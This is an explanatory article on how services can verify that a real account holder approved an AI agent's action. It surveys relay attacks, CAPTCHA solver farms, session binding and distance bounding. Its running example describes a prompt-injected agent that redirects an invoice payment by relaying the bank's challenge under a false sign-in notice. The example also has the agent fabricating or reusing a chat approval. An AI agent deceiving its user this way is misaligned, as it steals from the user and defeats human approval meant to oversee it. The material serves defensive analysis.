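# Proving that a live human authorised an AI agent's action when human presence can be relayed or hired

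## The problem of forwarded proofs of human presence

A proof of human presence is evidence that a living person, and not software alone, took part in an online interaction. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as typing out distorted letters or picking the photographs that contain a traffic light. Other kinds include touching a USB security key, scanning a fingerprint and showing a face to a phone camera. Whoever receives any of these requests can forward it to a person somewhere else and send back that person's genuine answer, and better puzzles and sensors do not prevent this. Businesses called solver farms pay workers to answer forwarded CAPTCHAs.

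The same weakness now arises with AI agents. An agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a task in ordinary language and operates other software to carry it out. It can read mail, fill in forms and move money, and some of its actions are important enough that the other party wants a human's approval first. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that promotes passkeys (signing keys that replace passwords), services lack a reliable common way to verify who authorised an agent's action, under what conditions and within what limits. Yubico (2026) already markets a security key for agent approvals, among other uses, and *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports on fingerprint authentication for agents from a company named Token.

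### One invoice and four parties

The owner of a small company might leave the bills to an AI agent. When a supplier sends an invoice for $4,800, the agent, running on the owner's laptop, opens a session with the company's bank and requests the transfer. The bank then asks for proof that the account holder approved it.

The bank here is the *service*, the party that will carry out the action and must decide whether a human approved it. The laptop and all its software are the *platform*. The account holder is the *approver*, and the phone or security key they answer with is the *approver's device*.

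Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, a formal study of human approval for agents, work out what the first three of these can do. The approver can read the laptop's screen and type on its keyboard, but everything that travels from there to the bank passes through the laptop. They make the worst-case assumption that the agent controls the laptop completely and is trying to convince the bank that the human approved a message they never approved. Encryption between the laptop and the bank doesn't help, because it starts on the laptop. The agent can read what the approver types, change what the approver sees, and hold back or invent messages to the bank. Even an agent that didn't start out hostile can be turned against its user by instructions hidden in the text of an invoice, an attack called prompt injection.

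*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design that gives agents their own signing keys, assumes a weaker attacker. It treats the agent and every program the agent starts as untrusted, but relies on the software that launches the agent and owns its network connections. An attacker with administrator rights on the laptop is out of scope. That is reasonable for someone who manages the laptop, but the bank doesn't manage it and usually can't tell whether it has been compromised. It is therefore better to test a defence on the assumption that the attacker controls the whole laptop.

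The bank sees less than any other party. It receives messages and can accept them, refuse them or ask for more. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, that when an agent works inside a customer's own browser session, the service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service is honest and executes exactly the action that the human approved, so the remaining concern is the approval itself.

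An honest approver is assumed to follow the procedure and be able to keep a short secret, such as a password, off the laptop. A dishonest approver colludes with the agent, perhaps out of laziness or to have something to blame later.

The approver's device counts as a separate party only if the agent cannot operate it. Breckenridge and colleagues treat the device as one form of "trusted entity", which could also be a bank branch or protected hardware attached to the laptop. They assume that an agent cannot physically press a button. A mailbox does not qualify, because if the bank emails a six-digit code and the agent has access to the owner's email, the agent can approve its own payment without any human taking part.

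A phone has a screen and its own connection to the bank. A plain security key has neither, so it receives the request through the laptop. Because the key has no screen, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for passkeys, requires the laptop to display any prompt. An account holder who touches the key therefore relies on the laptop's description of what the touch is for.

### Challenges, signatures and keys

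Suppose the account holder has enrolled a security key with the bank. The chip in the key generated two linked numbers: a private key, which it kept, and a public key, which it sent to the bank. A *digital signature* is a value that the chip computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but producing a fitting signature requires the private key. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail.

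When the request for $4,800 arrives, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The bank generates a *nonce*, a random value that it will use once, notes that it belongs to this transfer, and sends it to the laptop as a *challenge*.
2. The laptop hands the challenge to the security key.
3. The account holder touches the key, and the chip signs the nonce.
4. The laptop returns the signature. The bank checks that it issued this nonce and has not already accepted an answer to it, and that the signature fits the public key on file.

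The chip signs the nonce *n* with its private key *k*, producing *s* = Sign(*k*, *n*). The bank accepts *s* if *n* is still outstanding and Verify(*K*, *n*, *s*) holds, where *K* is the public key. A real passkey signs a few more items along with *n*, including the website's address and a marker that somebody touched the device. The ordinary sign-in procedure does not include the amount or the payee; the bank keeps them in its records with the nonce.

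According to NIST's *Glossary*, a list of digital-identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a signature protects the origin and integrity of a message but doesn't stop someone from sending it twice. The nonce prevents this reuse. The glossary's definition requires a nonce to be new but allows it to be predictable, which is too weak for an approval. If a bank numbered its challenges 1, 2, 3, the laptop could work out tomorrow's number and have the account holder sign it today. W3C therefore requires the service to generate random challenges in an environment it trusts, and recommends at least 16 bytes. That allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, too many to guess.

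Once the bank has verified the signature, it may give the laptop a *token*, a piece of data that the bank will accept as evidence that the check took place. A token saves the account holder from touching the key at every click. It is also easier to misuse than a signature, which is valid for only one challenge. Many tokens are bearer tokens, and Ganesan explains that whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits.

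Software that can read a private key can copy it. A *hardware-bound key* avoids this because a chip creates, stores and uses the key internally and is designed never to release it. NIST's guidelines call such keys non-exportable and require them at the highest level of assurance. Passkeys that synchronise between a person's devices do not qualify because synchronising copies the key.

A hardware-bound key shows the bank that the answer came from one particular chip, provided the key has stayed secret, but not what led to the request. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sovio, 2026) points out that once an agent has an open signing session, the chip cannot distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker planted in something the agent read. The agent can therefore get an attacker's request signed without stealing the key.

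The private key that matches the public key on file could still be stored in a file on the laptop instead of in a chip. *Attestation* addresses this with another signing key, which the manufacturer builds into the device. At enrolment, the device uses this built-in key to sign the new public key. The bank checks that signature against the manufacturer's certificate to learn the device's model and how that model protects its keys.

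However, attestation identifies a kind of device, not its owner. W3C warns that an attestation alone does not show that it came from the device the user meant to enrol. An agent that controls the laptop during enrolment could substitute someone else's genuine security key of the same model. The account holder might discover the swap if they later tried to sign in from another machine and their own key failed, but they might not notice if they only ever used the one laptop. Enrolling at a branch, or before the agent has access to the laptop, avoids the problem.

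### Replay, phishing and relay

These tools stop some attacks completely. In a *replay*, the agent keeps the signed approval for the $4,800 and submits it again a week later to get another $4,800. The bank now expects an answer to a different nonce, so it rejects the old approval, whether or not that approval was honest.

*Phishing* deceives the approver. The account holder follows a link in an email that appears to come from the bank and types a one-time code into a copy of the bank's website. The attackers then enter the code at the real bank before it expires. NIST uses this example to explain that codes people type in never count as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session for which the person entered it. Passkeys resist phishing because the browser, not the person, supplies the site's address, and the device signs that address along with the nonce. The bank therefore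 rejects a signature made for a look-alike address.

In a *relay attack*, the attacker forwards the bank's live challenge to a distant person or device and sends the genuine answer back to the bank. This requires neither an old message nor a fake website.

*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) traces the relay attack to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays correspondence chess against two grandmasters, taking white in one game and black in the other. She copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are really playing each other, and she is certain of either one win or two draws without knowing any chess. In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the trick to protocols for proving identity. Adi Shamir had said that one such protocol, which he had helped to design, would remain secure after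 a million runs in a shop owned by the Mafia. Desmedt and colleagues showed that the shop could simply forward the exchange, and the relay attack has also been called "mafia fraud" ever since. Avoine and colleagues stress that the attack relies on no flaw in the protocol, so conventional security mechanisms do not stop it.

An agent could use a relay to redirect the invoice payment while the account holder is travelling. The account holder has the security key and a tablet, and the agent runs on both the tablet and the laptop left behind. On the laptop, the agent changes the invoice so that the money will go to a different account, requests the transfer and receives a challenge. It forwards the challenge to the tablet with a notice that the bank session has expired and the account holder should sign in again. The account holder touches the key, and a few seconds later the bank has a signature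 over the right nonce, from the right chip, with the touch marker and the bank's own address.

Every check passes, and no message in the exchange is forged. The nonce doesn't prevent the attack, because the answer is fresh. Nor does the phishing protection, because the session really is with the bank, and the agent controls the software that reports the address anyway. The only falsehood is the notice on the tablet, which the bank never receives. W3C acknowledges in its standard that when a device can be invoked remotely, others can trick a person into authorising a malicious request even if the device checks that the person is present.

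Phishing and relaying can overlap, since an impostor who types a stolen code into the real site within a minute is also relaying it. The distinction still matters because a signed address defeats the look-alike site but doesn't stop the agent's relay.

### From any human to one human and one payment

Most experience with forwarded proofs comes from checks that have to establish less than the bank's does. A car with keyless entry has to establish that its key is close by. A CAPTCHA has to establish that some human is at work, so a hired worker who has never heard of the website is as good as the visitor. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) observes that websites never had to separate whether a visitor is a person from whether an agent is allowed. The bank does, because it needs the account holder to agree to this specific payment. *What proof of human presence must mean* (Gervais,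 2026) likewise holds that checks on agents must both establish human presence and link a deliberate approval to a specific action.

If a check requires a signature from the account holder's security key, an attacker gains nothing by hiring a worker at a solver farm unless the worker can also use the key.

A bank cannot treat forwarding as proof of fraud, because legitimate approvals may be forwarded too. When a car unlocks for a key that is a kilometre away, the distance shows that something has gone wrong. But an account holder who approves an invoice from a train, while the laptop sits in the office, is doing what the bank hopes for. Ganesan's design depends on such remote approval. It sends approval requests to the human's own device, and the procedure is the same whether the agent runs on a nearby laptop or in a distant data centre. Some forwarding is also unavoidable when all the laptop's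 traffic with the bank goes through software that the agent may control.

The cases the bank has to rule out are harder to observe. Somebody other than the account holder may have touched the key. The account holder may have touched it thinking the request was for something else, or may have handed the key to an assistant or the agent's operator and stopped monitoring its use. The bank receives the same kind of signature in each case. For the $4,800, *authorisation* means agreement by a person who is entitled to give it, knows what it covers and is free to refuse. The four steps of the exchange don't directly test any of these conditions.

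A defence that works well against relays in other settings may verify the wrong fact when used for agent approvals. If a bank required the security key to be within ten metres of the laptop, it would reject an account holder approving an action from a train and accept a colleague who had picked the key up from the desk.

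## Paid solver farms and tokens bound to a session

People have sold answers to forwarded CAPTCHAs since at least 2006, and researchers have studied the trade by buying answers and by signing up as workers. Most buyers want to open accounts or place orders in bulk with a program. Some designers now try to stop them by making each proof valid only for the browser that obtained it.

### The path of a CAPTCHA token

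Early CAPTCHAs were pictures of distorted text. Most large websites that use CAPTCHAs now have a *behavioural CAPTCHA*, in which a script on the page records the visitor's behaviour, such as mouse movements, and may also show a puzzle. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examined six of these systems, including Google's reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Turnstile, and found that websites use all six in the same way.

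In this example, the service is a website, and a separate company, the CAPTCHA provider, runs the check for it. The provider gives the website a public *site key* that identifies it and a secret that only the provider and the website's server hold. When someone buys a concert ticket, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The browser opens the page. The website sets a cookie, a small piece of data by which it will recognise this browser later, and the page loads the provider's script.
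2. The script sends the site key to the provider, which may return a puzzle.
3. The script reports the visitor's behaviour and any solution. The provider works out how likely the visitor is to be a bot, keeps the result and returns a token that refers to it.
4. The browser submits the ticket order together with the cookie and the token.
5. The website's server sends the token and the shared secret to the provider, which replies with a verdict or a score.

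The provider sends the browser a token instead of the score because a dishonest visitor could alter a score. Tokens also expire, in Google's case after two minutes. However, the five steps allow one browser to open the page in step 1 and place the order in step 4 with a token that a different browser earned in step 3.

A solver farm takes over steps 2 and 3. The customer's program opens the page and sends the farm the page's address and site key. Software on a worker's computer then presents itself to the provider as a visitor to that page. The provider observes a real person and issues a real token, which the farm returns to the customer's program to submit. The check in step 5 succeeds because the token is genuine, recent and meant for the right website. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this with their own test page. The farms returned valid tokens for it without ever visiting it.

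Nguyen and colleagues point out that solver farms don't stream CAPTCHAs to their workers. The provider sends the challenge directly to the worker, and only the token has to travel back to the customer. This also applies to the small moving games that other researchers had proposed as CAPTCHAs because a farm would struggle to stream them to a distant worker.

### What the farms' customers want

A worker's software needs the address of the page under attack, so anyone who poses as a worker can see which pages customers are targeting. After studying the customer interfaces of six farms, Nguyen and colleagues joined two of them as workers, using four virtual computers. To avoid helping the customers, they altered the site key in each task before it reached the provider. The provider returned an error, and the farm moved on to the next task.

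They collected data for 92 days between March and August 2023, with a two-month gap when their university's network failed. They recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 sites and count each request as an attack. About 60% concerned Twitter, mostly to create accounts. Three of the researchers sorted the more frequent targets into 34 categories. Requests for Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil arrived just as sales opened. Other customers were filing claims in class-action settlements, trying to get visa appointments, or only downloading public records from government websites. Identity fraud, the category closest to the invoice example, accounted for 845 requests, some aimed at a bank.

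These numbers measure demand at two farms, one of which supplied nine tenths of the requests. They don't measure how many attacks succeeded, since a website may have accepted the token and still blocked the customer for other reasons.

### From hired workers to software

The farms that Nguyen and colleagues came across charged about $1 to $4 for 1,000 answers. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found similar prices in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, buying answers from eight businesses for $1 to $20 per 1,000. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most of the businesses got 86–89% of answers right. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to between $0.50 and $1 as recruitment moved to lower-wage countries. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

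People did nearly all of this work because software was less accurate and more expensive. A program written for reCAPTCHA's distorted words solved 30% of the puzzles in an older version and 18% in a newer one, while human workers solved 75–90%. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and was 30% accurate would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than paying people $0.50 per 1,000 solved. CAPTCHA providers usually changed their puzzles long before then.

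The farms still multiplied, and *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) recounts a 2019 survey that confirmed 152 solving businesses around the world. By then, image recognition was removing the workers' advantage. In *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021), a program solved picture puzzles about as accurately as the workers at five human-based businesses, and more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest business. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), an AI solver passed 181 of 206 live reCAPTCHA puzzles at the first attempt.

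Farms now sell both kinds of answer through the same interface. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven solving businesses that charged $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 solves. All seven returned a valid token in every one of 100 trials against reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a picture puzzle, and the six that offered Turnstile did the same against it. Two businesses took only 4–11 seconds, which Ousat and colleagues take as a sign of full automation. Three others took 40–90 seconds, which fits either a human worker or a real browser controlled by software. The timings suggest that software has taken over much of the trade, but they can't show how much work people still do.

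A website can't tell from the token which kind of answer the customer bought. Ousat and colleagues conclude that holding a token is not evidence of humanity. A CAPTCHA token therefore wouldn't show the bank in the invoice example that any human took part, let alone that the account holder did.

### Binding a token to the browser that earned it

*Session binding* makes a token valid only in the session it was issued for, where a session is the series of requests that a website treats as coming from one visitor. The provider records some facts about the browser that obtains the token and checks whether they match the browser that later presents it. If a worker obtained the token and a customer's program presents it, the facts should differ. The defence works as long as the customer cannot reproduce the facts recorded from the worker's browser.

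Paul, Hossen and Hei (2026), in *ThermoCAPTCHA*, apply session binding to the farms. Their system replaces the puzzle with a single picture from a thermal camera, which records body heat but little detail. A script in the browser adds a nonce and the time to the picture, signs the result and sends it to the CAPTCHA server, where an image-recognition model looks for a live human. If it finds one, the server issues a token containing

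- a user identifier *u*, such as a network address,
- a session identifier *s*,
- a device fingerprint *d*, which is a combination of details that a browser reveals about itself and its computer,
- the nonce *n* and an expiry time *e*.

For their security proof, Paul and colleagues write the token as

*T* = Enc(MAC(*u* ‖ *s* ‖ *d* ‖ *n* ‖ *e*)).

The sign ‖ joins the values end to end. MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the secret key can compute from the data, and Enc is encryption. When a browser presents *T*, the server observes that browser's values *u*′, *s*′ and *d*′, recomputes the code from them and accepts the token only if the two codes match.

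The heat check performed well in small tests. With the user about a metre away and facing the camera, the model classified 116 of 120 pictures correctly, which Paul and colleagues report as an accuracy of 96.70%. It also rejected a printed photograph and a heated mannequin. Paul and colleagues then asked 50 people, 20 of them with visual impairments, to complete three ThermoCAPTCHA and three reCAPTCHA checks each. Sighted participants succeeded in 94.7% of ThermoCAPTCHA attempts and 82.5% of reCAPTCHA attempts. For visually impaired participants without their glasses, the rates were 95.2% and 48.4%. Participants also finished ThermoCAPTCHA sooner, but the timing method favoured it, because the clock for reCAPTCHA started when the challenge appeared and the clock for ThermoCAPTCHA started only when the browser submitted the picture.

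A worker at a solver farm is a live human and will pass a heat check, so the system's resistance to farms depends entirely on the token.

### Ways around the binding

Paul and colleagues tested forwarding by obtaining 1,600 valid tokens on one device and trying each of them once from another, with a different fingerprint, session and network address. The server rejected all 1,600. The comparison evidently works when these values differ, but they differed in every trial, so the result provides little evidence about whether it would stop an attacker who copies them.

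The proof has the same limitation. Paul and colleagues derive a zero probability of reuse by assuming that forwarding a token always changes at least one of *u*, *s* and *d*. If a customer can present the same three values as the worker, the codes match and the server accepts the token.

Farms were already helping customers do this in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues found that all six farms let a customer route the worker's traffic through a network address the customer chose, so that the worker and customer appeared to be in the same place. All six also let the customer specify the browser fingerprint the worker should show, and some sent the worker's fingerprint back for the customer's program to imitate. When the website and the CAPTCHA provider belonged to the same company, customers could also share their cookies.

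Neither team tried these methods on ThermoCAPTCHA. A farm would also need to match its session identifier, which farms in 2023 had no reason to offer. But the customer's browser has to hold something that identifies its session, and the customer has good reason to share it with the farm. Security designers usually assume that the owner of a session wants to keep it private, but here the owner has hired the worker.

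A farm could also forward the picture instead of the token. In 2010 the customer's program sent the farm an image of the distorted text and entered the farm's answer into its own session. In the same way, a worker could take the thermal picture and the customer's program could submit it. The server would then issue the token directly to the customer's session, with the customer's real address and fingerprint, so the binding would not detect the farm because the token never moved between sessions.

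The signature on the picture doesn't prevent this. The browser sends its public key with the signature, and the server uses that key to check the signature. Paul and colleagues describe no earlier step in which the server learns whose key it is. Any program can therefore generate a new key pair, sign any picture and send the matching public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the picture since it was signed, but not that a camera on the user's computer took it.

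A related weakness is that the browser picks the nonce, whereas the bank picks it in the invoice example. The CAPTCHA server checks only that the nonce is new and that the stated time is less than two minutes ago. Software that controls the browser could add a new nonce and the current time to last week's picture and sign the result with a new key. Paul and colleagues tried 2,500 times to replay or alter messages and failed every time, but they did not try re-signing an altered message. This attack would be harder if the server chose the nonce and already knew a key held in the user's hardware.

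Few computers have thermal cameras, so Paul and colleagues propose falling back on a traditional CAPTCHA when a computer lacks one. A farm's customer could also, more easily, report having no camera and receive a puzzle that the farm already solves.

### The added cost of forwarding

The best argument for session binding is that it can be useful even if it is breakable. A customer can use an unbound token on any machine, so spare tokens are easy to resell. Binding prevents this by making the farm prepare each answer for one particular session, which shuts out casual buyers and makes the rest pay more.

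Ousat and colleagues' results support this. They tested the same seven businesses on reCAPTCHA v3, which scores the browser session instead of showing a puzzle. The businesses' average success rate was 23%. Three never reached the passing score, and the best reached it in 63% of trials. Scoring a session differs from binding a token to it, but both make a token from an unrelated browser less useful.

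However, an attacker may have to bear the extra cost only once. Ousat and colleagues next gave AI agents a normal Chrome browser signed in to a Google account with a long history of ordinary use. They made 100 attempts with each combination of two agent programs and several language models. Some agents failed to complete the login form, but every completed login passed the check. The same account worked for different agents, so an attacker who obtained such an account could keep using it. Ousat and colleagues recommend using attestation to tie trust to a device, so that an attacker can't transfer that trust by signing in on another device.

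Whether a higher cost is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA should be judged as a cost to the attacker's business. They use an estimate that each spam message earns about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, a spammer has to send 100 messages from each new email account to recover the cost of its CAPTCHA. If the email company closes the account before then, the spammer loses money.

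The same charge gives a single large payment almost no protection. At $4 per 1,000, each forwarded token costs 0.4 cents. Even if session binding raised that price a thousandfold, an attacker would pay only $4 to redirect a $4,800 payment.

### One-time codes and a "yes" in a chat

A one-time code that the bank texts to the account holder's phone is as easy to forward as a CAPTCHA token. The bank can bind the code to the session that requested the transfer, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it in their own session.

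Binding the code to a session doesn't stop the agent, because the agent requested the transfer. When the account holder reads the code from the phone and types it into the laptop, the agent receives it in the session where the bank expects it. The false sign-in notice that misled the travelling account holder would work here too.

A "yes" in a chat is even weaker evidence. Suppose the agent asks in its chat window whether to pay the supplier, then reports the answer to the bank. The bank has only the agent's report that the account holder agreed. The agent can invent that report or reuse a "yes" given to a different question. The chat operator could sign a token containing the answer, a session identifier and an expiry time, but the token would still record whatever the laptop sent.

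A solver farm and its customer have to make two browsers look like one, but an agent running on the account holder's laptop does not. Of the ready-made agents that Ousat and colleagues tested, only an extension running inside a user's own signed-in Chrome browser consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. Such an agent already has the account holder's network address, browser fingerprint, cookies and session, so a check that compares them will succeed whether or not the account holder approved the payment.

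## Measuring distance to detect a relay

The girl in Conway's chess puzzle needs time to carry each move from one grandmaster's board to the other. Nobody notices the delay in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move, but an umpire who timed every reply would detect it if the grandmasters had to answer at once. *Distance bounding* applies this idea to electronic keys and cards. One device times another's reply and calculates the maximum distance between them, since no signal travels faster than light. A solver farm can copy the facts that session binding compares, but it cannot shorten the time a signal needs to travel.

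### Unwitting and willing key holders

*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) describes a version of the attack that starts in a restaurant whose owner belongs to a criminal gang. A customer is about to pay while another gang member is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's. When the customer's card starts to identify itself to the restaurant's equipment, the gang member presents a fake card to the jeweller. A hidden radio link carries the jeweller's questions to the customer's card and the answers back. The customer thinks they are paying for a meal, and the jeweller thinks the customer is standing in the shop. A relay attack like this, in which the key holder doesn't know that anything is wrong, is called *mafia fraud*.

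In *terrorist fraud*, the key holder helps an accomplice impersonate them. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) gives the example of a traveller who crosses a border under someone else's name. The customs officer's equipment sends questions, the traveller forwards them by radio, and the real owner of the identity answers from elsewhere. The owner never gives away the secret key. Avoine and colleagues' definition requires that the help give the accomplice no advantage in any later attack, so the traveller will need the owner again at the next border. They also define *distance fraud*, in which a dishonest key holder, acting alone, pretends to be closer than they are.

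Bengio and colleagues considered having both sides identify themselves, but a gang can forward questions and answers in both directions. They instead proposed a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The officer shuts the card inside the cage during the questions and answers. A fake card in the cage can't communicate with accomplices outside, whether the real key holder is a victim or a helper. *Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) compares several general techniques other than distance bounding and also concludes that only isolation protects against all three frauds. A cage is practical at a border post but not for an approver's phone, which has to receive the bank's request over a network.

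### Timing single bits

The device that does the timing is the *verifier*, and the device that answers is the *prover*. Suppose the answer arrives a time Δ*t* after the verifier sent its question. The signal has covered the distance *d* twice, and the prover has spent at least *t*ₚ processing the question. With *c* for the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond,

*d* ≤ *c*(Δ*t* − *t*ₚ)/2.

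If an answer takes 100 nanoseconds and the prover needs at least 20 nanoseconds for processing, the prover is at most 12 metres away. This limit is very sensitive to the assumed processing time. A prover that answers one microsecond sooner than the verifier thought possible will seem 150 metres closer than it is.

Timing an ordinary signature doesn't work for measuring distance. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, point out that a low-cost card takes milliseconds to do its cryptography, while the timing can tolerate an uncertainty of only tens of nanoseconds. Distance-bounding protocols therefore do the slow calculations outside the timed part, in which the devices exchange single bits.

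Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first such protocol in 1993. It has *n* timed rounds.

1. The verifier picks *n* random challenge bits, and the prover picks *n* random response bits.
2. In each round, the verifier sends its next challenge bit and starts the clock. The prover immediately returns its next response bit.
3. After the last round, the prover signs the list of challenges it received together with the responses it sent. The verifier checks the signature and the times.

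An attacker with a fake card next to the verifier has to answer before the real prover's response could arrive. The attacker can collect the responses early by sending the prover guessed challenges, but then the prover signs the guesses. The signature will match the verifier's list only if every guess was right, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ for n rounds, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 32 rounds.

The protocol described so far allows distance fraud because a dishonest prover can send each response before the challenge arrives. Brands and Chaum's second version prevents this. The prover first *commits* to *n* secret bits by sending a value that fixes them without revealing them. It then answers each challenge of 0 with the secret bit and each challenge of 1 with the opposite bit, so it has to wait for the challenge.

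Hancke and Kuhn wanted a protocol for contactless cards, which draw their power from the reader. They removed the final signature and had the verifier and the card share a secret key.

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. Both devices use the nonce and the key to calculate 2*n* bits, which they arrange in two rows of *n*.
3. In each round, the verifier sends a random bit. The card returns the next bit from the first row if the challenge is 0, or from the second row if it is 1, and erases the bit it didn't use.
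4. The verifier compares the answers with its own copy of the rows and checks the times.

An attacker can again send the card guessed challenges early. Half the guesses are right and produce the correct answer. When a guess is wrong, the card has erased the bit the attacker needed, so the attacker has to guess the answer and is right half the time. The chance of surviving a round is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the chance of surviving n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ, or about one in 10,000 for 32 rounds. The protocol needs 78 rounds to match the security of 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's protocol. An attacker who could run it twice with the same nonce would learn both rows, so Hancke and Kuhn either limit the card's speed or let the card add its own nonce.

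Secure distance bounding depends on the radio as much as on the protocol. Hancke and Kuhn calculated that the signals of an ordinary contactless card can resolve distance only to about a kilometre. They proposed ultra-wideband radio instead, whose very short pulses can resolve centimetres. Clulow, Hancke and colleagues found in *So Near and Yet So Far* (2006) that an attacker could beat several other published protocols by sending guessed bits early, and that channels not designed for minimal delay make distance bounding less secure. An ordinary receiver, for example, samples each bit near the middle of its duration. An attacker with better equipment can read the bit as soon as it starts, and the time this saves hides part of the relay's delay.

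Neither protocol stops terrorist fraud. A willing key holder who can read the two rows could send both to an accomplice standing next to the verifier, and the accomplice could then answer every challenge in time without having the key. Hancke and Kuhn assume that this won't happen. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) extends Brands and Chaum's protocol to prevent it by linking the possible answers to the secret key, so that anyone who has both answers for every round can work out the key. The key holder can then help only by letting the accomplice impersonate them from then on. That may deter people who want to keep control of their key, but not someone who is prepared to hand over the card itself.

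### Chip cards and car keys

Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, carried out the restaurant attack that Desmedt and colleagues had described twenty years earlier. They attacked Chip & PIN, the British system in which customers insert a bank card and type a PIN. In their scenario, a diner pays $20 for a meal while the waiter's accomplice buys a $2,000 ring. Drimer and Murdoch bought a used payment terminal on eBay, replaced everything inside except the keypad, screen and card slot, and connected it to a laptop. For the accomplice, they ground down the back of a real card, soldered thin wires to its contacts and ran them to a second laptop in a backpack. The false terminal showed the small amount and recorded the PIN, which a speech program read out to the accomplice.

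With the merchant's and cardholder's consent, the researchers tried the equipment on a working shop terminal, and the payment went through. They also tested it on a handheld device that generates codes for online banking. The relay still worked reliably when they added three seconds between each command and its reply. In that time, a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach a real card 450,000 kilometres away, farther than the Moon, and return.

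A shorter time limit would have given only limited protection. A chip card's calculation could take about 100 milliseconds, and the terminal supplies the clock that controls the card's speed. An attacker who ran the clock 1% fast would gain a millisecond, in which a signal travels 300 kilometres. Drimer and Murdoch also considered asking merchants to compare the number on the card with the number on the receipt. That would catch a careless thief, but merchants have little reason to check when somebody else bears the loss.

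They therefore adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to cards with metal contacts and built a version with 64 rounds. A guessing attacker would succeed about once in 100 million attempts. They calculated that an attacker who used every trick the researchers could think of and relayed signals at the speed of light would have to be within about six metres. This was a laboratory prototype, in which the "card" and the "terminal" were on the same chip and connected by up to two metres of cable, but it showed that the required circuits were small.

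Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, tested systems that open a car while the key stays in the driver's pocket. The car transmits a weak signal with a range of one or two metres. A key that receives it replies with a stronger signal that carries up to about 100 metres. The car's designers had treated the reply as evidence that the key was close. Francillon and colleagues held one loop antenna near the door handle and another near the key, joined by a cable or a radio link. They had to relay only the car's weak signal, because the key's reply reached the car directly.

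The tests covered ten car models from eight manufacturers, including one system sold as an accessory. The cable relay opened and started every car at every cable length tested, up to 60 metres. With an amplifier, the antenna could activate some keys from eight metres away. The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000. Stronger encryption would not have stopped the attack, because the relay did not need to read the messages. If a car had kept a log, it would have recorded that the owner's key opened it.

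Timing measurements by Francillon and colleagues explain why the cars couldn't detect the relay. A 30-metre radio link added about 120 nanoseconds, while the cars accepted delays of between 35 microseconds and more than 10 milliseconds, depending on the model. Tightening these limits would not have been enough, because the keys' reply times varied too much. Over ten exchanges, the gap between the fastest and slowest replies was 11 microseconds for the most consistent key, about 90 times the delay that the relay added, and 436 microseconds for the least consistent. The researchers recommended a new design based on distance bounding. In the meantime, owners could keep the key in a metal-lined case until they reached the car, which is only slightly inconvenient. They could also remove the key's battery, but would then have to unlock the door with the backup metal key and hold the electronic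 key close to a set spot in the car to start the engine.

### Contactless fraud and passkey sign-in

Protection has spread slowly. *SoK: Stealing Cars Since Remote Keyless Entry Introduction* (2025), a survey of attacks on car keys, lists relays among the old problems that still need a workable solution, although some newer keys use ultra-wideband radio to measure distance. For payments, *SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments* (2025) notes that Visa and Mastercard have proposed relay protection for contactless cards. The paper reports that no card or terminal was known to offer it, and cites earlier research that found the proposed protocols ineffective.

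In 2007 the UK payments association knew of no relay fraud against Chip & PIN, which Drimer and Murdoch attributed to the many easier ways of stealing from cards. Criminals now use relays against contactless cards, and an ordinary phone can replace the modified terminal. *Dutch Police Arrest Two Over NFC Relay Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports the arrest of two people suspected of stealing more than $400,000 by phoning victims, posing as a bank's helpdesk, and persuading them to install an app and scan their own cards with it. TechRadar's *Android users targeted by new WindRelay malware which can clone contactless cards* (2026) describes a similar campaign that used deceptive calls and phone malware, in which a 13-minute call could end with a loan paid out to the criminals.

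Distance bounding is well suited to stopping this kind of fraud. A contactless card should be within a few centimetres of the terminal that charges it, so a terminal that could measure the distance properly would refuse a card on the other side of the country, whatever the caller had told the victim.

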